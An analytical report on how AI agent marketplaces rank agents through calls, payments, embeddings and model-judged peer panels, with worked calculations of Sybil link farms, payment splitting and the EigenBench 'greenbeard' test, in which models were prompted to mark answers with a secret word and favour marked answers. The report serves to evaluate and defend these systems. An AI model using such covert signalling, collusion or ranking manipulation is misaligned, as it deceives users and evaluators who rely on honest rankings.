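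An agent can also vouch for another without rating a particular job. Nookplot, a platform for agents, runs PageRank on such public vouches with d = 0.85. According to its documentation, a ring of fake accounts vouching for one another keeps a total PageRank near zero. The documentation also says that, by default, accounts with less than half the average score have no influence on others' trust scores. These claims conflict with the PageRank equation if the restart is spread evenly over all N accounts. A fake account that nobody vouches for gets about 0.15/N, which is below the threshold. But if the fake accounts form a ring in which each vouches only for the next, each score s satisfies s = 0.15/N + 0.85 × s, so s = 1/N, which is the average score and twice the threshold.

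One advantage of payments is that some are expensive to fake. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Ramji and colleagues, who collected 66 million such payments from 2026, describe what it costs an attacker to add one. An attacker who pays its own service loses only the transaction fee, while paying an outsider costs the full amount plus the fee. The attacker can't create a payment from an honest buyer. A payment is therefore stronger evidence when the payer and payee are separate, but the ledger does not show whether they are. The buyer also pays before seeing the result, so a first payment shows only that the buyer chose the service. Repeated payments are better evidence of satisfaction.

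### AgentRank-UC: asking the callers

*Internet 3.0* proposes to build links from private calls by having the callers report them. At the end of each hour or day, a caller sends a marketplace operator a signed summary for each agent it used and each type of task. The summary gives the number of calls, the number of successes, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk, but not the content of the calls. The called agent may confirm how many calls it received, but only the caller reports how they turned out.

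The operator can compare the two counts, audit a random 1 to 5 per cent of the records, and lower the rank of agents it catches lying. Signatures show who sent a report but not whether it is true, as *Internet 3.0* acknowledges. Comparing counts catches a caller that invents calls on its own, but not two colluding agents that confirm each other's figures.

The ranking method, AgentRank-UC, turns these reports into two tables of links, one for usage and one for competence. Let N(i,j) be the number of calls from agent i to agent j for one type of task, and S(i,j) the number that succeeded, with older calls counting less. The usage weight of the link is simply N(i,j). The competence weight is

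C(i,j) = N(i,j) × ln(1 + e^u),

where u is a measure of how well the calls went:

u = θ₁ × ln(q/(1 − q)) − θ₂ × ln(1 + delay) − θ₃ × ln(1 + cost) − θ₄ × risk + θ₅ × quality.

The designer chooses the five weights θ. The number q is the success rate, adjusted so that one success out of one call does not count as a perfect record: q = (S + a)/(N + a + b), where a and b are small positive constants. If there are several types of task, the method adds up their weights.

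As in EigenTrust, the method then divides each caller's weights by their total. It runs PageRank separately on the two tables, which gives agent j a usage score x(j) and a competence score y(j). Each calculation has its own value of d and its own restart distribution, which may be even or favour agents with outside certificates. The final score of agent j is x(j)^m × y(j)^(1 − m), rescaled so that all scores sum to 1, where m is between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of usage. Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance. For example, an agent with a usage score of 0.09 and a competence score of 0.01 has the same ordinary average as an agent with 0.05 for both, but with m = ½ the first gets 0.03 and the second gets 0.05 before rescaling.

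The two tables overlap because the number of calls also appears in the competence weight. The following figures are calculated for the simplest case, in which only success matters (θ₁ = 1 and the other weights are zero) and a = b = 1.

| One caller's record with an agent | Usage weight | Competence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 1 success | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 calls, 10 successes | 10 | 24.8 |
| 100 calls, 50 successes | 100 | 69.3 |
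| 100 calls, no successes | 100 | 1.0 |

An agent that fails half the time but has had ten times as many calls gets almost three times the competence weight of an agent that has never failed. Popularity therefore raises both halves of a mediocre agent's score. An agent that has failed a hundred times in a row gets nearly as much weight as one that has succeeded on its only call.

No large collection of such reports exists yet, so *Internet 3.0* tests the method in a simulation with 100 agents and three types of task. Some agents are popular but mediocre, some are excellent at one task but little known, and some are cheap but risky. The paper claims that AgentRank-UC outperforms rankings based on usage or competence alone, but its results support only the claim about usage. AgentRank-UC clearly beat the usage ranking, but in the main comparison it only came close to the competence ranking,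 and a plain average of each agent's successes did better than both. When the researchers varied m while keeping the data fixed, the results for intermediate values always lay between those of the two separate rankings, so combining the scores never beat the better of the two.

At one point in the simulation, a popular agent became worse and a specialist became better. The score reflected both changes sooner when old calls lost half their weight every 4 reporting periods instead of every 16, but it was also less steady. New agents always had a score above zero, because both restart distributions give every agent a positive share. Fake identities also receive that share, so *Internet 3.0* proposes to limit the influence of new accounts at first and increase it gradually.

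Another experiment included a clique of 5 to 10 colluding agents that mostly called one another.

| Ranking method | Share of all standing that went to the clique |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |
| Average success rate | 6–7% |

AgentRank-UC scored the clique lower than the usage ranking did, but higher than the competence ranking did, because it includes the usage links that the clique was inflating. The clique was also easy to counter, because its members were slower and riskier than average, which the formula penalises, and they reported their results truthfully. The simulator generated each outcome from the agent's actual ability (about 50 per cent success for clique members) and recorded it. *Internet 3.0* calls strategic misreporting the most serious threat to the scheme, but no experiment includes a caller that lies about its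 results.

The paper also offers a proof that colluders can't take over the ranking. It shows that their share of usage standing is at most d + (1 − d) × v(S), where v(S) is their share of the restart. For 10 colluders among 100 agents, with an even restart and d = 0.85, this limit is 86.5 per cent. A further result limits their share of the final score if their competence standing stays the same. If they have 10 per cent of that standing and m = ½, the limit is 89 per cent. Their actual share may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show this.

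The condition that competence standing stays the same is also hard to meet, because more calls within the clique raise N(i,j) and therefore the competence weights. Since the weights are divided by their total, a colluder that calls only other clique members passes all its competence weight to them, even if it truthfully reports that half the calls failed.

### TraceRank: counting payments as endorsements

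*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) uses x402 payments, which are already public, so it doesn't need reports. The paper uses two invented services to show how counting payments or adding them up can mislead. One promises a million free tokens to anyone who sends a dollar, and attracts 10,000 newly created wallets. The other runs background checks, and 50 experienced traders and organisations have paid it $5,000 in total. The first service ranks higher by both number of payments and money received.

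They argue that ordinary PageRank would not fix this. On a payment network, it favours infrastructure such as currency issuers and exchange contracts, which receive transactions because the technology requires it and not because anyone prefers them. Their method, TraceRank, therefore starts from a seed score s(i) for each address, which may be based on trading success, social media, contributions to software projects or existing agent ratings. Addresses without such data start at zero.

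The weight of the payments from address j to address i is

F(j,i) = Σ ln(1 + value in dollars) × e^(−λ × age in days), summed over all payments from j to i,

where λ sets how fast old payments lose weight. The score of i is then

r(i) = s(i) + d × Σ r(j) × F(j,i)/F(i), summed over all addresses j that have paid i,

where F(i) is the total weight of all payments that i has received. Shi and Joo write α for d and leave its value open. The calculations below use 0.85.

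The important difference from PageRank is the division. PageRank divides an endorser's score among everyone it endorses. TraceRank divides by what the recipient has received, so the fractions F(j,i)/F(i) add up to 1 for each recipient. The sum is therefore a weighted mean, and a service without a seed score gets

r(i) = d × the weighted mean of its payers' scores.

Infrastructure no longer dominates, because a mean does not grow with the number of payers. In the example, the token service gets zero if the 10,000 new wallets all have a score of zero, and the background checker gets 0.85 if its 50 customers all have a score of 1.

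The same step has several drawbacks, which can be calculated from the formula. A service with a single customer whose score is 1 also gets 0.85, even if that customer has paid only one cent. The customer can give the same score to a thousand other services, because the formula does not divide the customer's score among them, whereas PageRank would. An attacker needs only one such payment. If the service that received it then pays any number of the attacker's other services, each of those gets 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, as long as nobody else pays them.

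Honest new customers with no reputation lower a service's score. If wallets with a score of zero add as much payment weight as the background checker already has, its score falls from 0.85 to 0.425. The drop is the same whether the wallets belong to new users or to a competitor. To protect its rank, a service would have to turn away customers without a reputation, including many newly launched agents.

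The logarithm makes such an attack cheap. Shi and Joo use it to limit the influence of very rich payers, but they apply it to each payment separately, so a payer can avoid the limit by splitting the money. A single payment of $100 has a weight of ln(101), or 4.6, while the same $100 split into ten thousand one-cent payments has a combined weight of 99.5. If the background checker's $5,000 came in 50 payments of $100, their total weight would be about 231, which a competitor could match with roughly 23,200 one-cent payments. Halving the checker's score would cost about $232 plus transaction fees, or less if the competitor's payments were more recent, because newer payments count for more.

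Most honest agents also split their payments already, because x402 charges per request. The logarithm barely reduces the weight of a one-cent payment, so it mainly penalises customers who pay for a large job all at once.

TraceRank also depends heavily on its seed scores. Shi and Joo conclude that it lets agents build trust without privileged curators or identity systems, but somebody has to decide which outside signals count toward those scores and how much. They suggest the ERC-8004 registry as one signal, but Xiong and colleagues found that fabricating a reputation there costs very little. Shi and Joo don't test TraceRank quantitatively on real or simulated payments, and they leave the comparison with simpler methods to future work.

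### TrustFlow: a reputation for each subject

AgentRank-UC can produce a separate ranking for each type of task, while TraceRank gives each service one number. TrustFlow, the scheme by Seliuchenko, gives each agent a list of numbers and lets the content of a dealing decide which part of a reputation passes along the link. It relies on embeddings. A language model converts a text into a list of numbers, 384 in this case, in such a way that texts on related subjects have lists that point in similar directions. The reputation R(j) of agent j is a list of the same length:

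R(j) = d × Σ w(i,j) × f(R(i), e(i,j)) + (1 − d) × T(j) + X(j), where the sum is over all agents i that link to j.

Here w(i,j) is the share of i's links that go to j, and e(i,j) is the embedding of what their dealing was about. T(j) replaces the restart distribution, and X(j) adds outside signals, such as j's standing on other platforms. The function f controls what reputation passes from i to j. One version, called projection, passes on only the component of i's reputation in the direction of e(i,j).

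For example, if the only subjects are contracts and X-rays, an agent might have a reputation of 0.9 for contracts and 0.1 for X-rays. Under projection, it has only 0.1 to pass on when it delegates the reading of an X-ray. A user's query also has an embedding, so the system can rank agents by comparing their reputations directly with the query.

Seliuchenko tested the scheme on 50 invented agents in eight fields. Of the 70 links with known content, 14 involved payment and counted three times as much as the others. Another 612 links had hidden content, as private calls would. For those, Seliuchenko used the average of the two agents' profiles in place of the content and reduced the link's weight to 0.3. The test then ran ten queries that each returned five agents, and measured precision, the share of results whose field matched the query. With 50 results in total, each one accounted for 2 percentage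 points.

Projection put an agent from the right field in 78 per cent of the places, and four other versions of f did so in 62 to 76 per cent. With more data (156 links of known content and none hidden), the best version reached 88 per cent.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the links. T(j) comes from the agent's own published content, so an agent that writes about medicine starts with a reputation that points towards medicine. Links pass on very little in one version of f, squared gating, which multiplies each of the 384 numbers in a reputation by the square of the matching number in the embedding. These squares add up to 1, so they average 1/384. With this version, the final reputations pointed in the same direction as the agents' own content, and precision was 72 per cent whether the network had 70, 156 or 682 links. This suggests that content alone would score about 72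 per cent, and that links added 6 points to the main result of 78, or three places out of 50. Seliuchenko does not report a run without links, which would have measured their contribution directly.

The attack tests use the same measure, starting from 78 per cent.

| Attack | What the attackers do | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pair, different field | Two finance agents link heavily to each other and make 82 calls to five well-connected agents | None |
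| Fake pair, same field | Two medical agents link heavily to each other and call four other medical agents | −4 points |
| Laundering | A malicious agent calls a clean intermediary, which calls a well-connected agent | None |
| Vote ring | Five finance agents form a closed loop with 75 heavy links | +2 points |

Seliuchenko concludes that TrustFlow resists all four attacks because precision never changes by more than 4 points. But precision measures whether an agent works in the right field, not whether it is honest, so it stays the same if a fraudulent finance agent replaces an honest one at the top of the results for a finance query. The vote ring even raised precision, probably because the ring pushed finance agents into places that agents from other fields had held.

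Other results show more directly whether the attackers succeeded. The two malicious agents in the main test ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50, although they had made 148 calls with hidden content. But reputation in TrustFlow flows from the caller to the called agent, so calls to well-connected agents can only benefit those agents. Seliuchenko notes that any reputation in the laundering attack also moves away from the attacker. None of the four attacks includes a more revealing case, in which honest, well-regarded agents call the attacker, perhaps because it did good work at first.

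The extra weight for paid work also offers limited protection. TrustFlow applies the factor of three before dividing each agent's links by their total, so paid links gain only at the expense of the same agent's unpaid ones. An agent that pays for everything it delegates has no more influence than one that pays for nothing, and a payment of one cent gets the same factor as a payment of a thousand dollars. Seliuchenko suggests making the weight grow with the logarithm of the payment, but did not test this.

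Moderation flags can lower an agent's reputation after the fact. A flag works as a negative link, with a strength β relative to ordinary links. Flags with cryptographic evidence count six times as much as flags without it. The calculation is certain to settle if d × (1 + β) is less than 1, so with d = 0.85 that guarantee requires β to be below about 0.18. The paper uses 0.15. In its test, flagging the two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60 to 66 per cent and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. But every flag in the test was deserved, so the test doesn't show what happens when malicious agents flag honest competitors. Flags can also slow the calculation, raising the worst-case number of rounds for an error of 0.0001 from 57 without flags to about 405 with them.

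An agent can also raise its reputation without links, through T(j). Seliuchenko weights an agent's published content by its quality and by how much others engage with it, and argues that a cluster of fake agents can reach only a low reputation because it has little content and no outside authority. That limit holds only if nobody outside the cluster links to it. AI systems can also produce plausible articles very cheaply, so fake agents need not lack content.

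## Can AI models rank one another by judging each other's answers?

Calls and payments show that one agent used another, but they are weak evidence that the work was good. Verdicts, in which one AI model reads another's answer and judges it, are more direct evidence. They don't require a marketplace operator or a blockchain, and models can produce thousands of them. They also raise the old circular problem of whose verdicts should count most.

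### Credit for cooperating with the good

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality*, applied the mathematics of PageRank to a circular definition of virtue, on which moral people cooperate with one another and withhold cooperation from the immoral. Everyone starts with equal credit. In each round, A earns credit for cooperating with B, in proportion to B's own credit:

m(A) = Σ k(A,B) × m(B), summed over all B and then rescaled,

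where k(A,B) measures how far A cooperates with B. The credit runs in the opposite direction from PageRank. A hyperlink raises the standing of the page it points to, whereas cooperation here raises the standing of whoever offers it.

Tyler Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, tried the idea on computer programs that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each turn, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The same two players meet many times, so they can reward or punish past behaviour.

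Aaronson and Singer-Clark defined two scoring rules. "Eigenjesus" measures cooperation from 0 to 1, so cooperating with a bad player never lowers a player's score. "Eigenmoses" measures it from −1 to 1, so a player raises its score by defecting against players with negative scores and lowers it by cooperating with them. *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a manual page for the Axelrod software library, which runs iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, gives both scores for four simple programs.

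| Program | Behaviour | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always cooperates | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Defector | Always defects | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | Cooperates until the opponent defects, then always defects | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The Defector has a score of zero under eigenjesus, so how the other players treat it doesn't affect their scores, and they tie. Under eigenmoses, the Cooperator scores lower because it always cooperates with the Defector.

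In Singer-Clark's larger tournament, the program that always cooperates came first under eigenjesus but below the median under eigenmoses. The eigenmoses winner was tit for two tats, a more forgiving version of tit for tat, which came sixth. The program that always defects came last under both rules. Aaronson thought these results matched intuition fairly well. He also noted a limitation in the tournament. Each program could base its moves only on how its partner had treated it, so it could not shun a partner that defected against everybody else.

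### The larger group wins

Aaronson himself described a case in which the scores go badly wrong. In it, 98 per cent of players are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2 per cent, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2 per cent are kind to one another and cruel to the majority in return. Both rules rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

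The majority can be much smaller than that. With a split of 51 to 49, eigenmoses gives every member of the larger group the same positive score, and every member of the smaller group the same score with a minus sign. Under eigenjesus, if a group has n members who cooperate with one another at a rate p and never with outsiders, each round multiplies every member's credit by n × p before rescaling. The group with the largest product eventually holds all the credit. A reader who commented on the essay had guessed this, objecting that the method measures something like "the product of in-group solidarity and group size". A smaller group can therefore win. Sixty players who cooperate with one another half the time have a product of 30, so they lose to forty who always cooperate, whose product is 40.

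Luca Trevisan, another computer scientist, objected that the scores cannot distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that the majority hates for being different. If the syndicate were the majority, its members would get the good scores.

Aaronson accepted the objection but thought a better definition could resolve it. His revised version accounts for who started a quarrel and what they knew at the time, so that a moral agent defects first only against those it has good reason to think immoral. He also denied believing that "the will of the majority always defines what's morally right". The revision would distinguish the syndicate from the persecuted minority, if someone has recorded who attacked whom. It would do less against a ring whose members only praise one another, because they never defect against anyone.

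In the same essay, Aaronson imagined a political system that finds a society's experts by asking people whom they trust. He conceded a problem that matters more for AI models. Google could learn from hyperlinks because people had reasons to make them other than raising a page's rank. If people report whom they trust only so that a system can rank experts, they can name whichever "experts" favor the result they want. Aaronson said he did not have a very good answer.

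### A panel of models with no outside examiner

*EigenBench*, which credits Aaronson's essay as its starting point, ranks language models by how well they follow a written set of values, called a constitution. One constitution describes universal kindness, and one of its criteria is to prefer the answer "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". Reasonable judges can disagree about which answer that is, so there is no answer key. The models under test also serve as the judges.

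Two models answer the same question, usually one from the internet forum AskReddit. A third model reads the constitution, writes a reflection on each answer, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The two models answer without seeing the criteria, and the judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. Every judge also sees each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever answer comes first or last. If the judge reverses its choice when the order changes, the comparison counts as a tie.

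The next step turns these verdicts into a strength s(i,j) for each judge i and model j. The researchers choose the strengths that best fit the data, on the assumption that judge i's possible verdicts on j and k have probabilities in the following proportions:

j wins : k wins : tie = s(i,j) : s(i,k) : λ(i) × √(s(i,j) × s(i,k)),

where λ(i) is the judge's inclination to declare ties. Each strength combines two lists of numbers, one for the judge's reading of the constitution and one for the model's character, so judges may interpret "kindness" differently.

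Judge i's trust in model j is then the estimated chance that i would choose j's answer as the best of all the models' answers. If there are no ties, this is s(i,j) divided by the sum of i's strengths for all models. A judge with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 for three models would give them trust of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These values form a table in which each row adds up to 1, and the EigenTrust iteration turns the table into scores. If each judge passed the role to the model whose answer it liked best, a model's score would be the share of time it spent as judge. Unlike the file-sharing version, the basic method has no seeds.

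The ranking of eight models from 2025 depended heavily on the constitution. The scores below use the Elo scale from chess, and a model with an equal share of the trust scores 1500. The last column gives each model's average rating of its own kindness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own kindness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
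| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

The models' self-ratings poorly predicted how the panel ranked them. Claude 4 Sonnet rated its own kindness lowest and came third, while Grok 4 gave itself full marks and came sixth.

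### Does the panel recognise merit?

*EigenBench*'s recursion assumes that kinder models are also better judges of kindness, as its conference slides openly state. This confuses doing a job well with judging it well, but the practical effect here is limited. Converted back from the Elo scale, the kindness scores give the most trusted judge about twice the influence of the least trusted, so the result is not very far from a plain average across the eight judges.

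*EigenBench* tested whether such a panel can find the truth by using 448 graduate-level science questions that have correct answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the true one, and a random ranking would come that close only about once in 200,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the panel can recognise competence when its members have some. The test gives little support for weighting the better performers more, because the top judge had only 1.6 times the influence of the bottom one.

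The three models in the test without a sibling from the same developer, Grok 3 Mini, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3, ranked a combined seven places too low, mostly because Kimi K2 fell from third to eighth. The Qwen and Llama families gained a combined seven places, and a Qwen model whose true rank was fourth came first. Siblings may tend to choose the same wrong answers, and a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will favour any model that chose it. Fifteen models are too few to establish this as the cause.

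Even a correct ranking shows only which models are better than others, not whether any of them is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. A panel of those six would have ranked one of them first, although none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

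For kindness, the only outside check was human opinion. Seven people, some of them the researchers themselves, made about 3,000 comparisons. *EigenBench* measures the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in the trust they give each model. It reports the same average distance, 0.313, between two humans as between a human and a model. But according to the printed formula, the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it rises to 0.366, so the models were closer to the humans than the humans were to one another. This comparison favors the models, because each person judged only about 50 scenarios, which makes human scores noisy, and the distance between two humans includes that noise twice.

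*EigenBench* also used the panel to test a method of training a model's character. It scored six models on how loving they were, and three of the six were versions of the same small Llama model. The ordinary version came last with 1426. A version instructed to be loving scored 1579, and one trained to have a loving character scored 1573. *EigenBench* presents this as a success for both the training and the measurement, and the ordinary Llama's low score suggests that the other two did not score well only because of a style all three share. But the two loving versions were also judges, and their scores gave them 52 per cent of the total influence over whether their own idea of being loving was what the constitution asked for.

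### Judges with a secret sign

Blind judging fails if models can mark their answers so that other models recognize them. In evolutionary biology, a "greenbeard" is an organism that carries a visible mark and helps others that carry it. *EigenBench* imitates this with a prompt that tells a model to include a secret word, "plebeian", in its answers and to prefer any answer containing it. The experiment began with three honest participants, all running on GPT 4.1 Mini, with neutral, corporate and Taoist personas. The researchers then added between one and five identical greenbeards running on the same model.

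The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. *EigenBench* reports that the honest participants' scores hardly changed, even when greenbeards were the majority. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers rescaled the honest scores to keep their average fixed, so only the differences among the three could have changed. The greenbeards also sometimes disobeyed and voted against their own side. *EigenBench* predicts that, with a more forceful prompt, they would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

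A simple calculation suggests they would not have to wait that long. Suppose honest judges spread their trust evenly, while each greenbeard trusts a marked model β times as much as an unmarked one. With H honest judges and G greenbeards, each greenbeard's score is then (H + βG)/(H + G) times an honest model's. With three honest judges, the greenbeards together hold the following shares of the total score:

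| Greenbeards | Share of the panel | Share of all trust, β = 2 | Share of all trust, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 48% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | 63% | 73% | 92% |

A single greenbeard with a strong enough bias takes half of the trust, because a high score gives its next verdict more weight. There is therefore no special threshold at 50 per cent of the panel. Honest judges could limit the greenbeards' share by marking them down, for instance because the word "plebeian" reads oddly when forced into an answer. A subtler sign would avoid that penalty.

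### Relatives that never agreed to cooperate

The same formula applies to unintended bias. A model may favour answers in its own style without any secret word or instruction to cheat.

A lone model with this bias gains little on a large panel. If one judge out of eight trusts itself twice as much as the others, and the rest are impartial, its score is 1.125 times theirs, a lead of about 20 Elo points. If four of the eight are copies that favour the same kind of answer, each of them scores 1.5 times as much as an outsider. That is a lead of 70 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place in the kindness ranking. This can happen even if the copies don't recognise one another, because each only has to favour the kind of answer it would write itself.

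The direct evidence on family bias in *EigenBench* is mixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a panel that already included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's score rose from 1530 to 1543. But Haiku scored slightly lower on the panel with Sonnet (1420) than on the one without (1427). In another test, five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles. Scores varied little between constitutions, and the researchers saw no sign that a model did better under the one it had written.

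Copies would be poor independent witnesses even if they had no bias towards themselves. If three separate judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, because one judge's mistake is often outvoted by the other two. Three copies that always agree are right 80 per cent of the time, like one. Between these extremes, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges is only as good as averaging

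n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of further judges can bring the total above 2. A recursive score makes no such deduction. It counts ten matching verdicts from ten copies as ten endorsements, and if the copies share a mistaken taste, it also raises the standing of the models that satisfy that taste.

Agents that run on the same model can act differently because their owners give them different instructions. When *EigenBench* combined five models with five personas, the persona explained 79 per cent of the variation in kindness scores and the model 21 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring for a market where many agents are built on a few models. But those figures describe how the 25 combinations scored when they were judged. They don't measure how much different instructions make two copies of a model disagree as judges, which independence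 requires.

*EigenBench* makes no correction for shared origin. Its largest run had 37 models, including six from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, and each had its own vote. Hiding which model wrote each answer removes favouritism based on names, but not favouritism based on shared taste. A ranking could give each family a single vote to divide among its members, or ignore models' verdicts on others in their family. Either rule requires knowing which models are related. A developer can declare that, but the owner of an agent may have reasons to hide which model it runs on.

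The nearest the researchers came to a correction was adding human judges. They reserved part of the restart for two people's verdicts, as EigenTrust does for seeds, and varied each person's share. With no human share, the scores of the six models in this test mostly lay between those that the two people would have given on their own. The test did not include a colluding group. In the greenbeard calculation, two greenbeards with β = 10 hold 75 per cent of the trust on a panel of five. Their share falls to 67 per cent if impartial humans supply 15 per cent of the weight, and is still 52 per cent if they supply half.

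## How much can fake agents and link farms gain?

A greenbeard gains only if its own endorsements count. PageRank with an even restart gives some weight to every participant's endorsements, including those of identities that nobody has ever endorsed. An attacker can therefore raise an agent's score by registering more agents and having them all link to it.

John Douceur introduced the name for such attacks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which examined how a network could tell whether two identities belong to different parties. One option is to make all identities solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, so that one ordinary computer cannot answer for a hundred. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass for a hundred participants. If the puzzles are given at different times, one computer can solve any number of them. Douceur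 concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority that certifies identities can prevent the attack. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers that mention the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution.

### One target and a hundred fakes

Consider a market of 1,000 agents. The owner of one agent, called the target, secretly registers 100 fake identities ("fakes"). The total number of agents, N, is now 1,100, made up of 999 honest agents, the target and the 100 fakes. Each fake links only to the target, and the target divides its links equally among the fakes.

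Let t be the target's score, f the score of each fake and k the number of fakes. Let λ be the inflow, the amount that outsiders' links add to the target's score after damping. The PageRank equations are

f = (1 − d)/N + d × t/k

t = λ + (1 − d)/N + d × k × f.

Putting the first into the second gives

t = λ + (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N + d² × t,

and solving for t gives

t = λ/(1 − d²) + (1 + dk)/((1 + d)N).

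If no outsider links to the target, λ is zero. With d = 0.85 and k = 100, the target's score is about 46 times the average of 1/N (86/1.85). An agent that nobody endorses has 0.15 times the average, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 310. If the target doesn't link back to the fakes, the term d² × t disappears and the target's score is about 13 times the average (0.15 × 86).

Linking back matters so much because it lets the random reader return to the target. A reader who starts at a fake moves to the target with probability d. An agent cannot link to itself here, so a reader who leaves the target needs at least two clicks to return. The chance of returning before the next fresh start is therefore at most d², or 0.72, and the farm reaches that maximum. A reader who reaches the target then visits it 1/(1 − d²), or 3.6, times on average before the next fresh start, and 3.6 is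 the ratio between the two results.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* that, for a given set of identities, the target's score is highest only when every fake links only to the target, the target links only to fakes, and any links from outsiders go to the target. The target can link to all the fakes or to just one.

That proof assumes that agents cannot link to themselves. If a ranking system allows self-links, the target can link to itself so that the random surfer returns in one click, which raises its score to 86 times the average. An attacker can achieve the same result just by leaving the target without outgoing links if the system treats such agents as linking to themselves, the convention that already favours pure service providers.

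The following scores are multiples of the average, on the assumption that nothing flows in from honest agents.

| How the attacker's 101 identities link | Target | Each fake | Group's share of all standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All link only to honest agents | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| Fakes to the target, target to honest agents | 12.9 | 0.15 | 2.5% |
| In a ring, or everyone to everyone else | 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
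| Fakes to the target, target back to the fakes | 46.5 | 0.55 | 9.2% |
| Fakes to the target, target to itself | 86 | 0.15 | 9.2% |

### Where the extra score comes from

The last three groups in the table have the same total because none of them links to outsiders. If a closed group of n identities receives nothing from outside, its total score T satisfies

T = (1 − d) × n/N + d × T,

so T = n/N. The group's share of all standing equals its share of all identities, here 101 out of 1,100. A farm thus creates no standing of its own. It keeps what the restart hands out to each new registration, and a star-shaped farm concentrates almost half of that in the target.

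The attacker can do this without an attack edge, which is a link from an honest participant. For this reason, *MeritRank* (2022), a paper on reputation systems that tolerate fake identities, describes the attacker's possible gain as unbounded. The gain is unbounded relative to the average score, since each extra fake adds about 0.46 to the target's multiple of that average. But the target's share of all standing is limited to d/(1 + d), or 46 per cent. With 1,000 fakes in this market, the target would hold 23 per cent.

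A larger market does not reduce the multiple, because N cancels out. A hundred fakes lift the target to 46 times the average whether the market has a thousand agents or a million. However, the leading honest agents may be further above the average in the larger market.

Honest endorsements add little by comparison. Under the farm formula, a link from an agent with r times the average score and L outgoing links adds as much to the target's score as r/(L × (1 − d)) fakes. A link from an agent with an average score and ten outgoing links is worth two-thirds of one fake. If that agent had a hundred times the average score, its link would be worth 67 fakes. When registration is free, an unknown agent therefore has little reason to win over ordinary customers to raise its rank.

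An agent with honest customers can still use a farm to gain more score from them. The farm multiplies the inflow λ by 1/(1 − d²), or 3.6, because the target no longer permanently loses any of its score to outsiders. The inflow adds λ/(1 − d), or 6.7λ, to the group's total score.

A farm breaks the assumption that each participant has only one identity, and its links express no judgement. Each fake makes just one link, so a cap on links per agent would not affect the fakes, but a price per identity would. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that domain registration fees, hosting fees and the spammer's time limit the size of a farm, but a new wallet address for an AI agent costs almost nothing.

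Ignoring low-ranked accounts does not necessarily help either. With an even restart, Nookplot's threshold of half the average score stops neither a star nor a ring. In the star above, the links back to the fakes keep them over the threshold. Each fake has 0.55 times the average score, and that figure stays above 0.54 however many fakes the attacker adds.

A single fake agent raises an unendorsed target's score from 0.15 times the average to exactly the average. This fits a general theorem about every score that treats all participants alike, given in Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016). Starting the walk only at seeds treats participants differently, and a farm without outside endorsements then scores zero.

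### Would a lower damping factor help?

The damping factor d has two opposing effects on a farm. With a lower d, the fakes receive more score from the restart but pass on a smaller share of it through their links. The table shows the combined effect for 100 fakes, again in multiples of the average score.

| d | Target with links back | Target without links back | Multiplier on outside inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
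| 0.5 | 34.0 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 41.8 | 21.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 46.5 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.0 | 50.3 |

If the target doesn't link back to the farm, the farm gains most when d is about 0.5 and almost nothing when d is near 1. If the target does link back, the farm gains more as d rises, but reducing d from 0.85 to 0.5 only lowers the target's score from 46 to 34 times the average. The same change does much more to limit how far a closed group can multiply honest endorsements.

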